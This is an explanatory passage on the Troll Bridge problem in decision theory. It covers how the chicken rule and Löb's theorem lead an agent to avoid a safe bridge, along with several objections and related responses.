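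The probabilistic agent follows a version of the chicken rule:

```
define A():
    if P(cross) = 0:      return cross
    if P(not cross) = 0:  return not cross
    if crossing has the higher expected utility:  return cross
    return not cross
```

The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first line. The agent gives probability 1 to everything S proves and 0 to everything S refutes. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10":

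1. Suppose that X is provable, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of X. If crossing has a positive probability, its expected utility is therefore −10, which is worse than 0.
3. The agent therefore did not cross because of the comparison. It must have crossed because P(cross) = 0.
4. The troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10, so X is true.
5. S can follow these steps and so proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, it proves X.

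The agent is now certain that crossing leads to an explosion, so it refuses to cross however small the loss would be. If the loss were only 0.000001, crossing would have the higher expected utility unless the chance of an explosion were above about 99.99999%, but the agent would still refuse. Making the agent cross when its options tie does not help if the troll also punishes crossing because of a tie.

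Sauer objects that the argument requires an agent that knows every consequence of its beliefs. A more limited agent might cross because it has not yet found the proof of X, and then step 3 fails. *Troll Bridge* answers that the agent only has to respect the proofs it has found and eventually find this one. Sauer replies that this assumes the proof exists, when deriving it also relies on the agent knowing everything S proves. Answering this would require reading "provable" as "provable within the agent's search" and using a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Another response is to loosen the link between proof and belief, so that a proof of X does not immediately make the agent certain of X. This can block the argument, because □X → X may then no longer be provable.

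The problem resembles a standard objection to evidential decision theory. Suppose a lesion causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory seems to imply that one should not smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. In Troll Bridge, a fault in the agent's logic takes the place of the lesion, and crossing is evidence of the fault. A commenter gives a chess example. A player who assumes that only a mad person would make a certain move will expect to play badly after it, and so will avoid it. The move may seem mad only because the player avoids it. The player should instead work out what the move leads to without assuming madness.

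Random crossings do not help the agent learn that the bridge is safe, because the troll can punish those too. *Musings on Exploration* describes the chicken rule as a form of exploration, since it makes an agent try actions it had ruled out. With a troll that punishes exploration, the argument from □X to X works as before. An agent based on logical inductors may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never choose to cross again. A learning agent that does no logical reasoning may also avoid the bridge if it crosses only when exploring, but if it starts with a high enough expectation, it crosses from the start and keeps crossing.

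Giving up conditional probabilities altogether is hard to defend as a response. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a set of bets that it will accept but that together guarantee it a loss. The post therefore favours evidential decision theory, but still treats Troll Bridge as a real problem for it.

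All these versions of Troll Bridge depend on some form of the chicken rule. *Troll Bridge* does not recommend simply dropping the rule, because without it the agent is exposed to ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common. It suggests that a full account of logical counterfactuals might replace the rule, or that the problem may be too hard to solve and agents will remain vulnerable to it.
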